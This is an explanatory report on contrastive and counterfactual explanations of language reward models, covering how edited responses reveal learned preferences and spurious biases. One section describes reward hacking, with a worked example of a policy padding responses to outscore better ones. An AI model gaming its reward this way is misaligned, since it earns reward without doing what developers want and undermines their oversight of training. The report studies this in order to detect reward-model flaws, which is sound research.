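# Contrastive explanations for language reward models and what they reveal about learned preferences

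## What does a reward model compute, and what would explain one of its choices?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, a score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, making high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score doesn't include any reasons, and contrastive explanation looks for them by experiment. A researcher takes two scored responses, changes one thing in one of them, and checks whether the change reverses which one scores higher. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to reward models in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* and describe their work as the first to do so.

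### From human choices to a score

Developers train a reward model on a large set of comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person (usually a paid annotator) preferred. Developers start with an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small output layer that produces a single number. These numbers are meaningless at first, and training adjusts the network so that the preferred response gets the higher number in as many comparisons as possible.

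To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

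The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to one half, large positive numbers to nearly 1, and large negative numbers to nearly 0. If one response scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that roughly 82 in 100 people would pick the first response.

Training then penalises bad predictions with a loss, which for a single comparison is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the human-preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. If the annotator in the example picked the response with 2.0, the loss is about 0.20 and the scores need little correction. If the annotator picked the response with 0.5, the loss is about 1.70, and the correction is more than four times as large and moves the two scores towards each other. The training data doesn't include the annotator's reasons. Any pattern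 that helps to predict the picks lowers the loss, whether it is factual accuracy or an accident of data collection.

Once the reward model predicts well enough, developers use it in place of the annotators. The language model they are training, called the policy, writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores each response, and people never read most of them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point.

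### A score means nothing on its own

Add 100 to both scores in the example. The responses now have 102.0 and 100.5, the difference is still 1.5, and the predicted probability is still 0.82. The same holds for any number $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone:

$$\big[r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big]=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the differences between those rewards. The loss therefore stays the same, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the original reward model from the shifted one. Policy training cannot distinguish them either, because the shift raises every policy's expected reward on that prompt by the same amount and leaves their ranking the same.

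So a score of 2.0 by itself carries no information about quality. A poem that scores 2.0 isn't necessarily better than tax advice that scores 1.0, because $c(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt. Score differences between responses to the *same* prompt are informative. Doubling every score would widen the gap from 1.5 to 3.0 and raise the predicted probability from 0.82 to 0.95, and the comparison data would provide evidence for or against that change.

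Training a reward model adjusts the difference between the scores of two responses, so a response that scored 2.0 could just as well have scored 102.0 if every other score shifted by the same amount. Jiang and colleagues point out that this is awkward for the usual techniques of explainable AI, which assume that the output being explained has a meaning of its own. An explanation of a reward model therefore has to be contrastive, meaning that it explains why one response scored higher than another. Even someone who cares about only one response has to compare it with something, if only an edited copy of it.

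The argument about constants has an exception, because developers train some reward models on ratings instead of comparisons. Such a model predicts separate grades for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and a further function combines them into one number. These grades are anchored to the scale that the annotators used. Jiang and colleagues treat both types of model alike, looking only at which of two responses gets the higher overall number. Throughout this report, the *chosen* response is the one that the reward model scores higher, and the *rejected* response is the one that it scores lower. Saying that a reward model "prefers" a response means only that it scores that response higher.

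### Why this one rather than that one?

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its first finding is that people who ask why something happened are asking "Why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unspoken. P is called the *fact* and Q the *foil*. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

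Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. A full explanation of why it labelled a picture "beetle" would have to list everything that makes something a beetle. An explanation of why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider" only has to mention that the animal has six legs. Miller's practical concern is that people rarely state their foil, so a system has to guess it. With a reward model, the rejected response is the foil, so there is no need to guess.

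A different foil may call for a different explanation. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a race at high altitude. The altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie if only Johnson does well in thin air, but it cannot explain why Johnson beat Williams if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist. Similarly, a response may score higher than a rude one because it is polite, and higher than a wrong one because it is correct.

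In Lipton's own account, a contrastive explanation cites a cause that made the difference between fact and foil. If Smith developed paresis and Jones did not, and only Smith had untreated syphilis, the syphilis explains the contrast. Lipton admits that real cases seldom differ in just one respect, and two responses from a language model may differ in length, tone, layout and half of their facts. The ideal experiment, he says, would compare an instance with itself, such as Smith as he is with Smith as he would have been without syphilis. A researcher can't do this with a patient but can come close with text, by copying the response, changing one property and having the reward model score the copy.

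### "If only" and "even if"

An altered copy that reverses the reward model's choice is a *counterfactual*. The term came into explainable AI largely through Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which is about automated decisions under European data-protection law. In their usual example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of some variables' values, together with other values that would have changed the outcome if all remaining variables had stayed constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though they add that several counterfactuals may help a person more than the closest one alone.

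A counterfactual explanation describes how a model's output depends on external facts, so anybody who can submit inputs and read outputs can check it without access to the model's internals. It differs from what Miller calls a justification, an argument that a decision was good, which may have little to do with how the decision was made. A language model can easily write a plausible essay on why one response is better than another. A counterfactual is harder to fake because it can be tested by making the change and seeing whether the reward model's choice reverses. With text, the difficulty is keeping all other variables fixed. Income is one cell in a table, but a rewriter, the language model that edits a response, can hardly make an answer more polite without changing anything else.

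A *semifactual* is an altered copy that leaves the choice unchanged. *Semifactual "even if" thinking* (McCloy and Byrne, 2002) gives the example of someone who forgets an umbrella and gets wet. "If only you had brought it, you would have stayed dry" implies that forgetting the umbrella was a cause of getting wet, while "Even if you had brought it, you would still have got wet" implies that it wasn't. The paper's first experiment used a story about an Olympic runner who takes a painkiller with known side effects, suffers them and narrowly misses a medal. "If only" thoughts about an earlier event led people to judge it more of a cause of the outcome, and "even if" thoughts led them to judge it less of one.

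Jiang and colleagues build on this result: they treat an attribute (a nameable property of a response, such as politeness) as strongly relevant to a choice if changing it yields a counterfactual, and as weakly relevant if changing it yields a semifactual. The psychology only shows how people reason about causes, however. Whether politeness matters to a given reward model depends on what the scores do, and here a semifactual is weaker evidence than it looks. Take the earlier pair, with the chosen response at 2.0 and the rejected one at 0.5, and three invented edits to the chosen response:

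| Edit to the chosen response | New score | Probability that it beats the rejected response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 0.82 | original choice |
| one synonym swapped | 1.9 | 0.80 | semifactual |
| made less polite | 0.9 | 0.60 | semifactual |
| made shorter | −0.3 | 0.31 | counterfactual |

The politeness edit clearly changes this imaginary reward model's score, while the synonym edit hardly changes it. Both edits still count as semifactuals because neither pushed the score below 0.5.

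Semifactuals do have a use of their own. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, note that they convince people more when the change is large. An applicant who hears that the bank would refuse the loan even at three times the stated income learns more than one who hears the same about double. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, add that an "even if" prompts the listener to wonder what else affected the outcome. If the bank refuses $70,000 and would also refuse $10,000, the amount is probably not the problem, and the credit score might be. They looked at about 10,000 of the best semifactuals that eight existing methods had produced on tabular data. In 89% of them, as the altered feature's contribution to the outcome weakened, that of some unaltered feature grew. That percentage shouldn't be assumed to hold for text, but the general point still applies.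 If a response still wins after a rewriter has made it rude, either something other than its politeness explains the win, or the rewriter accidentally improved something else while adding the rudeness. The second possibility is why Aryal and Keane's 2023 list of requirements includes a check that an unchanged outcome does not depend on interactions with other variables.

### Why not mark the words that matter?

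An older family of methods highlights the parts of an input that contributed most to an output. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows that this is much more useful when the output is compared with a foil, another output the model could have given. GPT-2, an early language model, continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary highlighting tends to pick out the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains why the next word is a verb ending in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". To explain why GPT-2 chose "barking" instead of "crying", the contrastive method picked out "dog". For "barking" instead of "walking", it picked out "stop".

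One of their three methods works by erasure. For each input word $x_i$ it computes

$$S(x_i)=\big[q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_t\mid x_{\neg i})\big]-\big[q(y_f\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a possible next word, $y_t$ is the word it predicted, $y_f$ is the foil, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with $x_i$ blanked out. A high value means that the word favoured the prediction over the foil. Yin and Neubig tested the methods on sentence pairs in which grammar dictates which earlier word ought to matter, with GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. The contrastive versions found the right word more reliably overall, while the plain versions did not always beat random highlighting. In a user study, contrastive highlighting also made people better at predicting which of two words GPT-2 would produce.

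They did not test reward models, and their technique fits them less well. GPT-2 chooses between two single words given one input, whereas a reward model compares two whole texts. The properties that might decide its choice, such as excessive length, often can't be located in any particular word. Blanking out words also leaves broken sentences, and a low score for a broken sentence may reflect only the broken grammar. Jiang and colleagues therefore require edited responses to be well-formed text, and they edit whole attributes.

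### One comparison and a general tendency

A contrastive explanation is local, meaning that it concerns one prompt and one pair of responses. Shortening one answer may reverse a choice without the reward model preferring long answers in general. A researcher needs many comparisons to establish a general preference, and the simplest summary of them is the *preference flip rate*, the share of comparisons in which changing a given attribute reverses the choice.

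Results at the two levels can differ. A reward model might favour long responses to requests for essays and short ones to greetings, and an average over both would show almost no effect of length. Flip rates also depend on how close the two responses' rewards were before the edit. An edit that lowers the preferred response's reward by 0.6 reverses the choice if the gap was 0.2 but not if it was 1.5, so the same reward model can appear sensitive on one dataset and insensitive on another. Jiang and colleagues caution that the sensitivities they measure reflect the dataset as well as the reward model.

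### When the reason is a bad one

Knowing what changes a reward model's score does not settle whether it should. Wachter and colleagues state that a counterfactual describes what a system's output depends on, which need not match reality. In their example, a man trusts a woman more because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would trust her less" correctly explains his trust, even though his belief about Capricorns is unfounded.

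A *spurious feature* is an attribute that changes the reward although, by a stated standard, it does not make the response better. A reward model that consistently prefers such a feature has a *bias*. Whether a preference counts as a bias therefore depends on the standard. For example, Jiang and colleagues list length among the known failings of reward models. A longer answer is often longer because it contains more of what the person needed, and preferring it is then not a fault. If the extra paragraphs only repeat earlier ones, the preference is spurious by a standard of correctness and usefulness. But if annotators like the padded version anyway, the reward model has made no mistake by the standard of what annotators prefer. Editing responses cannot settle which standard to use, so somebody has to choose one before calling any preference a bias.

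The choice matters for policy training. If every 100 surplus words add 0.1 to the reward, 100 words of padding on the better response in the running example would move the predicted preference from 0.82 to 0.83, and nobody checking the reward model's accuracy would notice. But the policy writes its own responses, and padding is easier to learn than being right. If the policy pads the worse response with 2,000 surplus words and the same rate holds, that response's reward rises from 0.5 to 2.5, above the better one's 2.0. The rate may well hold that far, because human comparisons rarely include responses with that much padding and so do little to constrain their scores.

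Reward hacking occurs when the policy earns more reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model, without getting better at what the developers wanted. The penalty on drift limits reward hacking, but it also limits improvements because it applies to every change in the policy's behaviour.

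## How are counterfactual and semifactual responses made and sorted?

Jiang and colleagues start with two responses that a reward model has already compared. A rewriter edits copies of both, changing one named attribute in each copy, and the reward model scores every copy. The new scores determine which copies are counterfactuals and which are semifactuals. Jiang and colleagues presented the method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025.

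### Four sets

Let $y^+$ be the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one, so that $r(x,y^+)>r(x,y^-)$. Let $E^+$ contain the edited copies of $y^+$, and $E^-$ the edited copies of $y^-$. Only one side changes at a time. An edited copy of the chosen response competes with the original rejected response, and an edited copy of the rejected response competes with the original chosen response. Ties aside, that gives two sets of counterfactuals, $C^+$ and $C^-$, and two sets of semifactuals, $S^+$ and $S^-$:

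$$C^+=\{y\in E^+ : r(x,y)<r(x,y^-)\},\qquad S^+=\{y\in E^+ : r(x,y)>r(x,y^-)\}$$

$$C^-=\{y\in E^- : r(x,y)>r(x,y^+)\},\qquad S^-=\{y\in E^- : r(x,y)<r(x,y^+)\}$$

Take an invented example. Someone asks how long to boil an egg. The chosen response scores 3.0: "Ten minutes gives a firm yolk. Cool the egg in cold water so that it peels easily." The rejected response, "About ten minutes", scores 1.0. The rewriter tries to make the chosen response worse and the rejected response better:

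| Edit | New score | Score of the opponent | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, less assertive ("Perhaps ten minutes...") | 1.8 | 1.0 | $S^+$, semifactual |
| Chosen response, less correct ("Two minutes gives a firm yolk...") | 0.4 | 1.0 | $C^+$, counterfactual |
| Rejected response, more informative (adds a time for soft yolks and a tip on peeling) | 3.3 | 3.0 | $C^-$, counterfactual |
| Rejected response, more engaging ("About ten minutes. Enjoy your breakfast!") | 1.6 | 3.0 | $S^-$, semifactual |

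Both counterfactuals had to cross the gap of 2.0 between the original scores. A reader of the table would conclude that correctness and informativeness mattered more to this choice than assertiveness and engagement.

Now suppose the rewriter tries to make the chosen response less clear by swapping plain words for technical ones, and the score rises from 3.0 to 3.5. The edited response still beats the rejected one, so it goes into $S^+$ along with the less assertive version, even though the two edits moved the score in opposite directions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. I think it matters most to someone looking for spurious features, who would want to catch a reward model that gives a higher score to a less clear answer, because the sorting labels clarity as weakly relevant.

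The obvious remedy is to record the size and sign of each score change as well as the set. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) judges an edit by whether the reward moved in the predicted direction, whether or not the choice reversed. Its examples show how much information can be lost when only the set is recorded. One prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B scored one response 7.06 and the other 0.30. When a rewriter put a direct answer ("No—cattle cannot fly") at the start of the weaker response, its score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer away from the start of the stronger response lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. Both edits had the predicted effect, but neither came close to reversing the choice. The same is true of the other two prompts that He and colleagues present in this way. All six edits moved the reward as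 predicted, and all six would be semifactuals under the rule of Jiang and colleagues.

### The fifteen attributes

Jiang and colleagues specified the attributes by hand in advance. Correctness, informativeness, relevance and helpfulness concern what the response contains. Clarity, coherence, complexity and verbosity concern how it presents that content. Appropriateness, assertiveness, engagement, neutrality and sensitivity have more to do with its manner. The last two are harmlessness and "avoid-to-answer", which is whether the response avoids answering the question.

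People who collect preference data were already using much of this vocabulary. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and all five appear among the fifteen attributes. This overlap is useful because the explanations use the same words developers already use to describe good responses. It also brings two problems, which can be seen in the HelpSteer2 ratings.

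One problem is that some attributes overlap. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that either rating predicts the other perfectly, but verbosity and helpfulness have a correlation of only 0.06. A rewriter that makes a response less correct will therefore usually make it less helpful too. If the correctness edit and the helpfulness edit both reverse the reward model's choice, the explanation lists two attributes when there may be only one cause.

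The other problem is that attributes such as coherence are vague. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. After the researchers discarded the least reliable ratings, it was 0.79 for correctness but only 0.43 for both coherence and complexity, although the annotators had received written guidelines and several rounds of clarification. An instruction to make a response less coherent leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and different rewriters may well interpret it differently.

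Some attributes, such as verbosity, have no obvious bad direction, since either padding or cutting an answer can make it worse. Lengthening and shortening an answer are therefore separate experiments, and we can infer little about one from the result of the other.

### Find the words, then edit around them

For each edit, the rewriter, a language model of the GPT-4 family, first picks out the words in the response that are relevant to the attribute, then edits the response around those words. In the egg example, to edit for correctness, the rewriter would pick out "ten minutes" and replace it with "two minutes", leaving the advice about cold water alone. Editing both responses in a comparison once for each of the fifteen attributes produces thirty edited responses.

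The first step is meant to keep edits small. A language model told only to "make this less correct" may write a new answer that also differs from the original in tone, length and layout.

He et al. tested a closely related procedure. Their rewriter receives short passages quoted word for word from the response, and edits those passages and as little else as possible. They compared it with a rewriter that received only the instruction, using 50 pairs of responses. Two judge models (language models used in place of human assessors) graded each edit from 1 to 10, with high grades for edits that made the intended change and preserved the rest of the response.

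| Kind of edit | Judge model | Instruction only | With quoted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a behaviour | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 9.60 |
| Adding a behaviour | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 9.49 |
| Removing a behaviour | GPT-5-mini | 7.97 | 9.32 |
| Removing a behaviour | GPT-4.1-mini | 8.43 | 9.19 |

The quoted passages made a clear difference to removals but almost none to additions. This is plausible because a rewriter can add a sentence almost anywhere but must find a behaviour before removing it.

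The quotations may not explain all of the improvement. The full procedure also removes behaviours that don't distinguish the two responses, which makes the rewriting easier, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. GPT-5-mini also did the rewriting, so half of the table shows its judgments of its own rewrites. The results from the second judge model show the same pattern, which is somewhat reassuring.

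A rewrite with high grades can still change more than the intended attribute. In one published example, the prompt is about why waves are always on land, and the rewriter had to add a request for clarification to the weaker response. It replaced an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon with that request. The score rose from −4.16 to −1.69, but the increase may be partly due to the loss of the irrelevant question. Finding the right words before editing reduces these off-target changes but doesn't eliminate them. Correcting for those that remain requires a different experimental design.

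### How often the edits reversed a choice

Jiang and colleagues took 150 comparisons from each of three datasets and explained the choices that three reward models made on them. The models came from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant. The main measure is coverage, the share of comparisons for which the method found at least one counterfactual for each response. Coverage was 69% on one dataset, 80% on another and 33% on HelpSteer2.

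The method was compared with two baselines. Polyjuice, a 2021 system for generating altered sentences, uses a fine-tuned GPT-2. The other baseline makes random perturbations that don't target any attribute. Neither exceeded 26% coverage. Polyjuice has no result for HelpSteer2, so random perturbation is the only baseline on that dataset.

The advantage on the first two datasets is far too large to be due to chance, which would typically move a coverage figure based on 150 comparisons by 6 to 8 percentage points in either direction. But GPT-2 produces much weaker writing than any model of the GPT-4 family, so the gap between Polyjuice and the new method reflects the rewriter as well as the attributes. The figures also combine the three reward models, so one whose choices reverse easily could be raising the average.

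It is also worth being clear about how much a coverage of 80% demands. The method gets fifteen attempts at each response and needs only one of them to succeed. Suppose that each edit had a 10% chance of reversing the choice, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of fifteen succeeds would be

$$1-0.9^{15}\approx 0.79$$

for one response, and about 0.63 for both. Real edits are not independent, because an edit is more likely to succeed when the original scores were close, and that helps all thirty at once. Still, the calculation shows that high coverage is compatible with most attributes failing to reverse most choices. Coverage measures whether the method usually has *something* to report. To compare the reward models, Jiang and colleagues use the results for single attributes instead.

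Coverage can also mislead, because a rewriter can always reverse a choice by ruining the chosen response. The counterfactual "If this answer had been gibberish, it would have lost" is true but useless. A good edit has to stay close to the original, which makes the choice harder to reverse.

*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) studies a related task, editing texts to change the label that a classifier assigns. Given a simple instruction, the language model Qwen3-32B changed the label of 16% of news articles, and the edited articles kept an average similarity of 0.86 to the originals (1 would mean identical in meaning, by a standard automatic measure). A more persistent procedure changed 97.5% of the labels, but similarity fell to 0.47, at which point the rewriter has more or less written a different article. Similarity often falls much less than this. On film reviews, the same procedure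 raised the share of changed labels from 68% to 97%, while similarity fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

Jiang and colleagues' edits were less diverse than those of the baselines; that is, the edited copies of a response resembled one another more. This is partly because the edits are meant to stay close to the original. If two edits each lie within a distance $d$ of the same response, they can't be more than $2d$ apart. The baseline edits don't have to change the words that matter, so they can fall anywhere in the text. That diversity isn't very useful if the changes rarely affect the reward model's choice. But low diversity is a problem when fifteen supposedly different attributes yield similar edits, because those edits amount to fewer than fifteen separate experiments.

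### Why HelpSteer2 was harder

Jiang and colleagues do not explain why coverage fell to 33% on HelpSteer2. Response length is a plausible cause, since changing one phrase alters much of a twenty-word answer but very little of a long one. If a response has ten paragraphs of sound advice, making one sentence less correct probably won't bring its score below that of a weaker rival. Similarly, one improved sentence in a rejected response would have to outweigh all its other faults.

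*Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (2023) reports that replacing a single word changed the label that classifiers gave to fewer than 10% of reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. The paper attributes this low figure to the reviews' greater length, because longer texts need more words changed.

The results of Wang, Wang and Feldhus complicate that explanation. Film reviews were the easiest texts to flip, although they are much longer than the news summaries and single sentences in the other datasets. With Qwen3-32B and the simple instruction, 68% of film reviews changed label, against 16% of news articles and about half of the sentence pairs. The two papers do not necessarily conflict. The first allowed only one word to change, so the change was proportionally smaller in a longer text. The second set no limit on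 how much the rewriter could change, and praise or complaint is easy to recognise and invert wherever it occurs in a review, whereas turning a sports story into a business story means replacing its subject.

Length should matter when edits have to be small and the reasons for the score are spread across the text. Edits that stay close to a few relevant words are small in this sense. A reward model's score for a long answer also probably depends on many parts of it, though the coverage figures can't show whether it does.

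Other properties of HelpSteer2 may contribute. Its responses average 1,493 characters, or roughly 250 English words. Jiang and colleagues put the length at about 800 words, which is hard to reconcile with that average. About 29% of its prompts are multi-turn conversations, so an edit may have to fit what came earlier. Most of its responses are already coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4, which leaves a rewriter little room to improve the coherence of a rejected one. Correctness correlates so closely with overall helpfulness that improving a rejected response may often mean correcting a fact. That is harder than introducing an error, because the rewriter has to produce the right answer.

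Grouping the comparisons by length and by original score gap, then checking which predicts failure, could easily separate these explanations. Without that test, the 33% shows that the method has trouble with this dataset, but length is only the most likely reason.

### The rewriter works without feedback

Jiang and colleagues give the rewriter the scores of the two original responses, which show which response won and by how much. But a gap of 2.0 may be large for one reward model and small for another, and the two scores don't show how an edit would change the reward model's score. The rewriter bases its edits on its own criteria for a good or bad response, and the reward model scores them only afterwards, so the edits may not include any counterfactuals.

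An empty set of counterfactuals is ambiguous. The reward model may be insensitive to the attribute, the original score gap may have been too wide for the edit to reverse, or the rewriter may have changed the response too little. Only the first explanation concerns the reward model's preferences.

In *iFlip*, the classifier checks each edited text, and if the label hasn't changed, the rewriter receives feedback and tries again. The process stops at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that contributed most to its decision, or the rewriter's own written criticism. Across three datasets and three rewriters, Wang, Wang and Feldhus report a 78.8% improvement in the rate of label changes over earlier methods, with a 4.95% loss of similarity. They also found that stopping at the first success matters, because further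 revisions sometimes undid the label change.

The same loop could work with a reward model, which would return a new score after every edit. But if a rewriter tries ten ways to make an answer less polite and only the tenth reverses the choice, the loop has selected that edit because it reversed the choice. The reversal may be due mostly to an unusual word or a lost detail rather than the change in politeness. More attempts therefore make each counterfactual weaker evidence that politeness matters, although failing to find any counterfactual becomes more informative.

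In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model to guide each response as it is generated, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A policy trained to write human-preferred responses proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the system favours those that lower the reward, with another term meant to keep the text fluent. The aim is to produce a good response that the reward model wrongly scores below a bad one. To find bad responses that it wrongly scores above good ones, they start from a policy trained on reversed preferences and steer it towards high rewards.

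Pathmanathan and Huang used the attribute prompts of Jiang and colleagues as a baseline, with reward models they had trained from Mistral 7B on two safety datasets. The prompts found bad responses that the reward models scored too high, but largely failed to find good responses that they scored too low. The guided search was better at finding those good responses. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that such errors depend on the particular reward model, including its architecture and training, and that a general list of attributes cannot anticipate them.

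That is a fair criticism of the list as a tool for finding errors, but the comparison didn't quite test explanation. Pathmanathan and Huang counted an edited good response only if judge models agreed that it was still good. Making a response less correct or less harmless usually makes it worse, so a reward model should usually lower its score. For Jiang and colleagues, a less correct response that gets a lower score is a good counterfactual, because it shows that the reward model's score depends on correctness. Pathmanathan and Huang also sampled only one round of edits per test example, to save money.

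The guided search has a drawback too. Its developers acknowledge that it finds failures without giving the reasons for them. In one of their examples, a refusal to help with a cyberattack scored −1.21, while a response containing instructions for the attack scored 2.08. The refusal is full of stray capitals and misspellings. The capitals, the misspellings, or the refusal itself may have lowered the score, and finding out which would take another round of edits, one attribute at a time.

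### What a fixed list leaves out

He and colleagues also object that high-level attributes are too coarse, even when they are broadly right. In one example, a user asks which of three animals are predators and which are prey. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave 5.13 to a response that labelled each animal and 1.45 to one that put the same classification in a sentence, with a small difference over the elephant. Adding labels or bullet points to the second response raised its score by 1.21, and removing them from the first lowered its score by 0.78. Layout is not one of the fifteen attributes, so an edit for clarity might also change the layout, and the explanation would then be that the reward model rewards clarity. A developer would have no reason to worry about that, but would have reason to check a claim that the model gives higher scores for bullet points.

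Jiang and colleagues' procedure works with any attribute that a rewriter can interpret, so the list can grow. At one edit per attribute and response, 150 comparisons require 4,500 edited responses, and each added attribute requires another 300. A longer list still doesn't help with a preference that nobody has thought of.

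## What did this method reveal about the reward models it was tried on?

Jiang and colleagues used their edited responses to compare three small reward models. Their best-supported finding is that v2, which OpenAssistant had trained on comparisons about harmful content, lowers its scores for such content more reliably than the other two. They also found that v2 scored a ruder response higher, though a larger test suggests that v2 has no general preference for rudeness.

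Two of the three reward models share an architecture and have 0.4 billion parameters each: OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large* (2023), here called v1, and OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), here called v2. The third, OpenAssistant's *oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5* (2023), here called pythia, has 1.4 billion parameters.

### From single edits to flip rates

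Jiang and colleagues drew 500 comparisons at random from each of three datasets. Two are branches of HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot replies. The "helpful" branch is about how useful the replies are, and the "harmless" branch is about whether they avoid doing harm. The third is HelpSteer2. The researchers kept only the comparisons on which all three reward models made the same choice, and had all three score the same edited responses, so differences between the models can't come from differences in the quality of the edits.

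For each attribute they then computed the preference flip rate. Write $m_i$ for the margin in comparison $i$, meaning the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, and $d_i(a)$ for the fall in the chosen response's score when the rewriter makes it worse on attribute $a$. Over $n$ comparisons, the flip rate is

$$\text{PFR}^+(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d_i(a)>m_i\big]$$

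where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If making the chosen response less correct reverses 60 choices out of 200, the flip rate for correctness is 30%. A separate flip rate, $\text{PFR}^-(a)$, covers edits that improve the rejected response, and counts how often the rise in its score exceeds the margin.

Sorting the fifteen attributes by flip rate gives a ranking for each reward model. To compare two rankings, Jiang and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of attributes and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

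$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings give $\tau=1$ and reversed rankings give $\tau=-1$. Suppose one model ranks the attributes harmlessness, relevance, clarity, verbosity, and another swaps relevance and clarity. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one isn't, so $\tau=(5-1)/6\approx0.67$. Fifteen attributes make 105 pairs, and two unrelated rankings would typically have a $\tau$ within about 0.2 of zero.

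| Models compared | harmless, chosen | harmless, rejected | helpful, chosen | helpful, rejected | HelpSteer2, chosen | HelpSteer2, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 and v2 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| v1 and pythia | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| v2 and pythia | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

"Chosen" and "rejected" here indicate which response the rewriter edited. Most of the rankings are similar. The two low values both involve v2 and come from edits to the chosen responses in the harmless dataset.

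### A check against v2's training data

In that setting, the attributes with the highest flip rates for v2 were harmlessness, avoiding an answer, sensitivity and neutrality. When the rewriter made a chosen response more harmful, its score often fell below that of the rejected response. Jiang and colleagues point out that v2 was the only one of the three models whose training included the harmless dataset. They treat the match as validation of their method, since a working method should identify the model trained on such data.

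The comparison between v1 and v2 supports this well. OpenAssistant lists three datasets for v1, which cover summaries, answers to web questions and synthetic instructions. For v2 it lists the same three plus Anthropic's data. On held-out Anthropic data, v2 agreed with the human choices 69.25% of the time and v1 55.62%, according to OpenAssistant's model card for v2, *Reward model trained from human feedback*. Guessing would give 50%. So v2 learned something from Anthropic's data that v1 lacks, and the flip rates differ where one would expect this to show.

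Pythia is a less clean control than Jiang and colleagues suggest. OpenAssistant's training settings for pythia reward models of this size include a tenth of Anthropic's data, so pythia may well have been trained on some comparisons about harm. Its ranking still resembles v1's much more than v2's, perhaps because a tenth of the data was too little to have much effect.

The four attributes at the top of v2's list may also reflect a single preference. When someone asks for help with something harmful, editing a refusal so that it answers the question also makes it more harmful, so edits for "avoiding an answer" and "harmlessness" can produce much the same text.

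The high rank for harmlessness means only that harmfulness reversed more of v2's choices than the other attributes did, not that v2 is good at recognising harm. V2 scores 36.7 on safety in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, where guessing would give about 25. The 36.7 is from the official leaderboard, as quoted in the model card of another small reward model, *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*.

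### What else moves a flip rate

As the formula shows, a flip rate depends on the margins as well as on how far the edits move the scores.

Scores from different reward models have no common unit, which is a good reason to compare the models by flip rate. Doubling all of a model's scores would double both the falls and the margins, leaving every flip rate unchanged. Average score changes would double too, so comparing models by them would first require putting the scores on a common scale.

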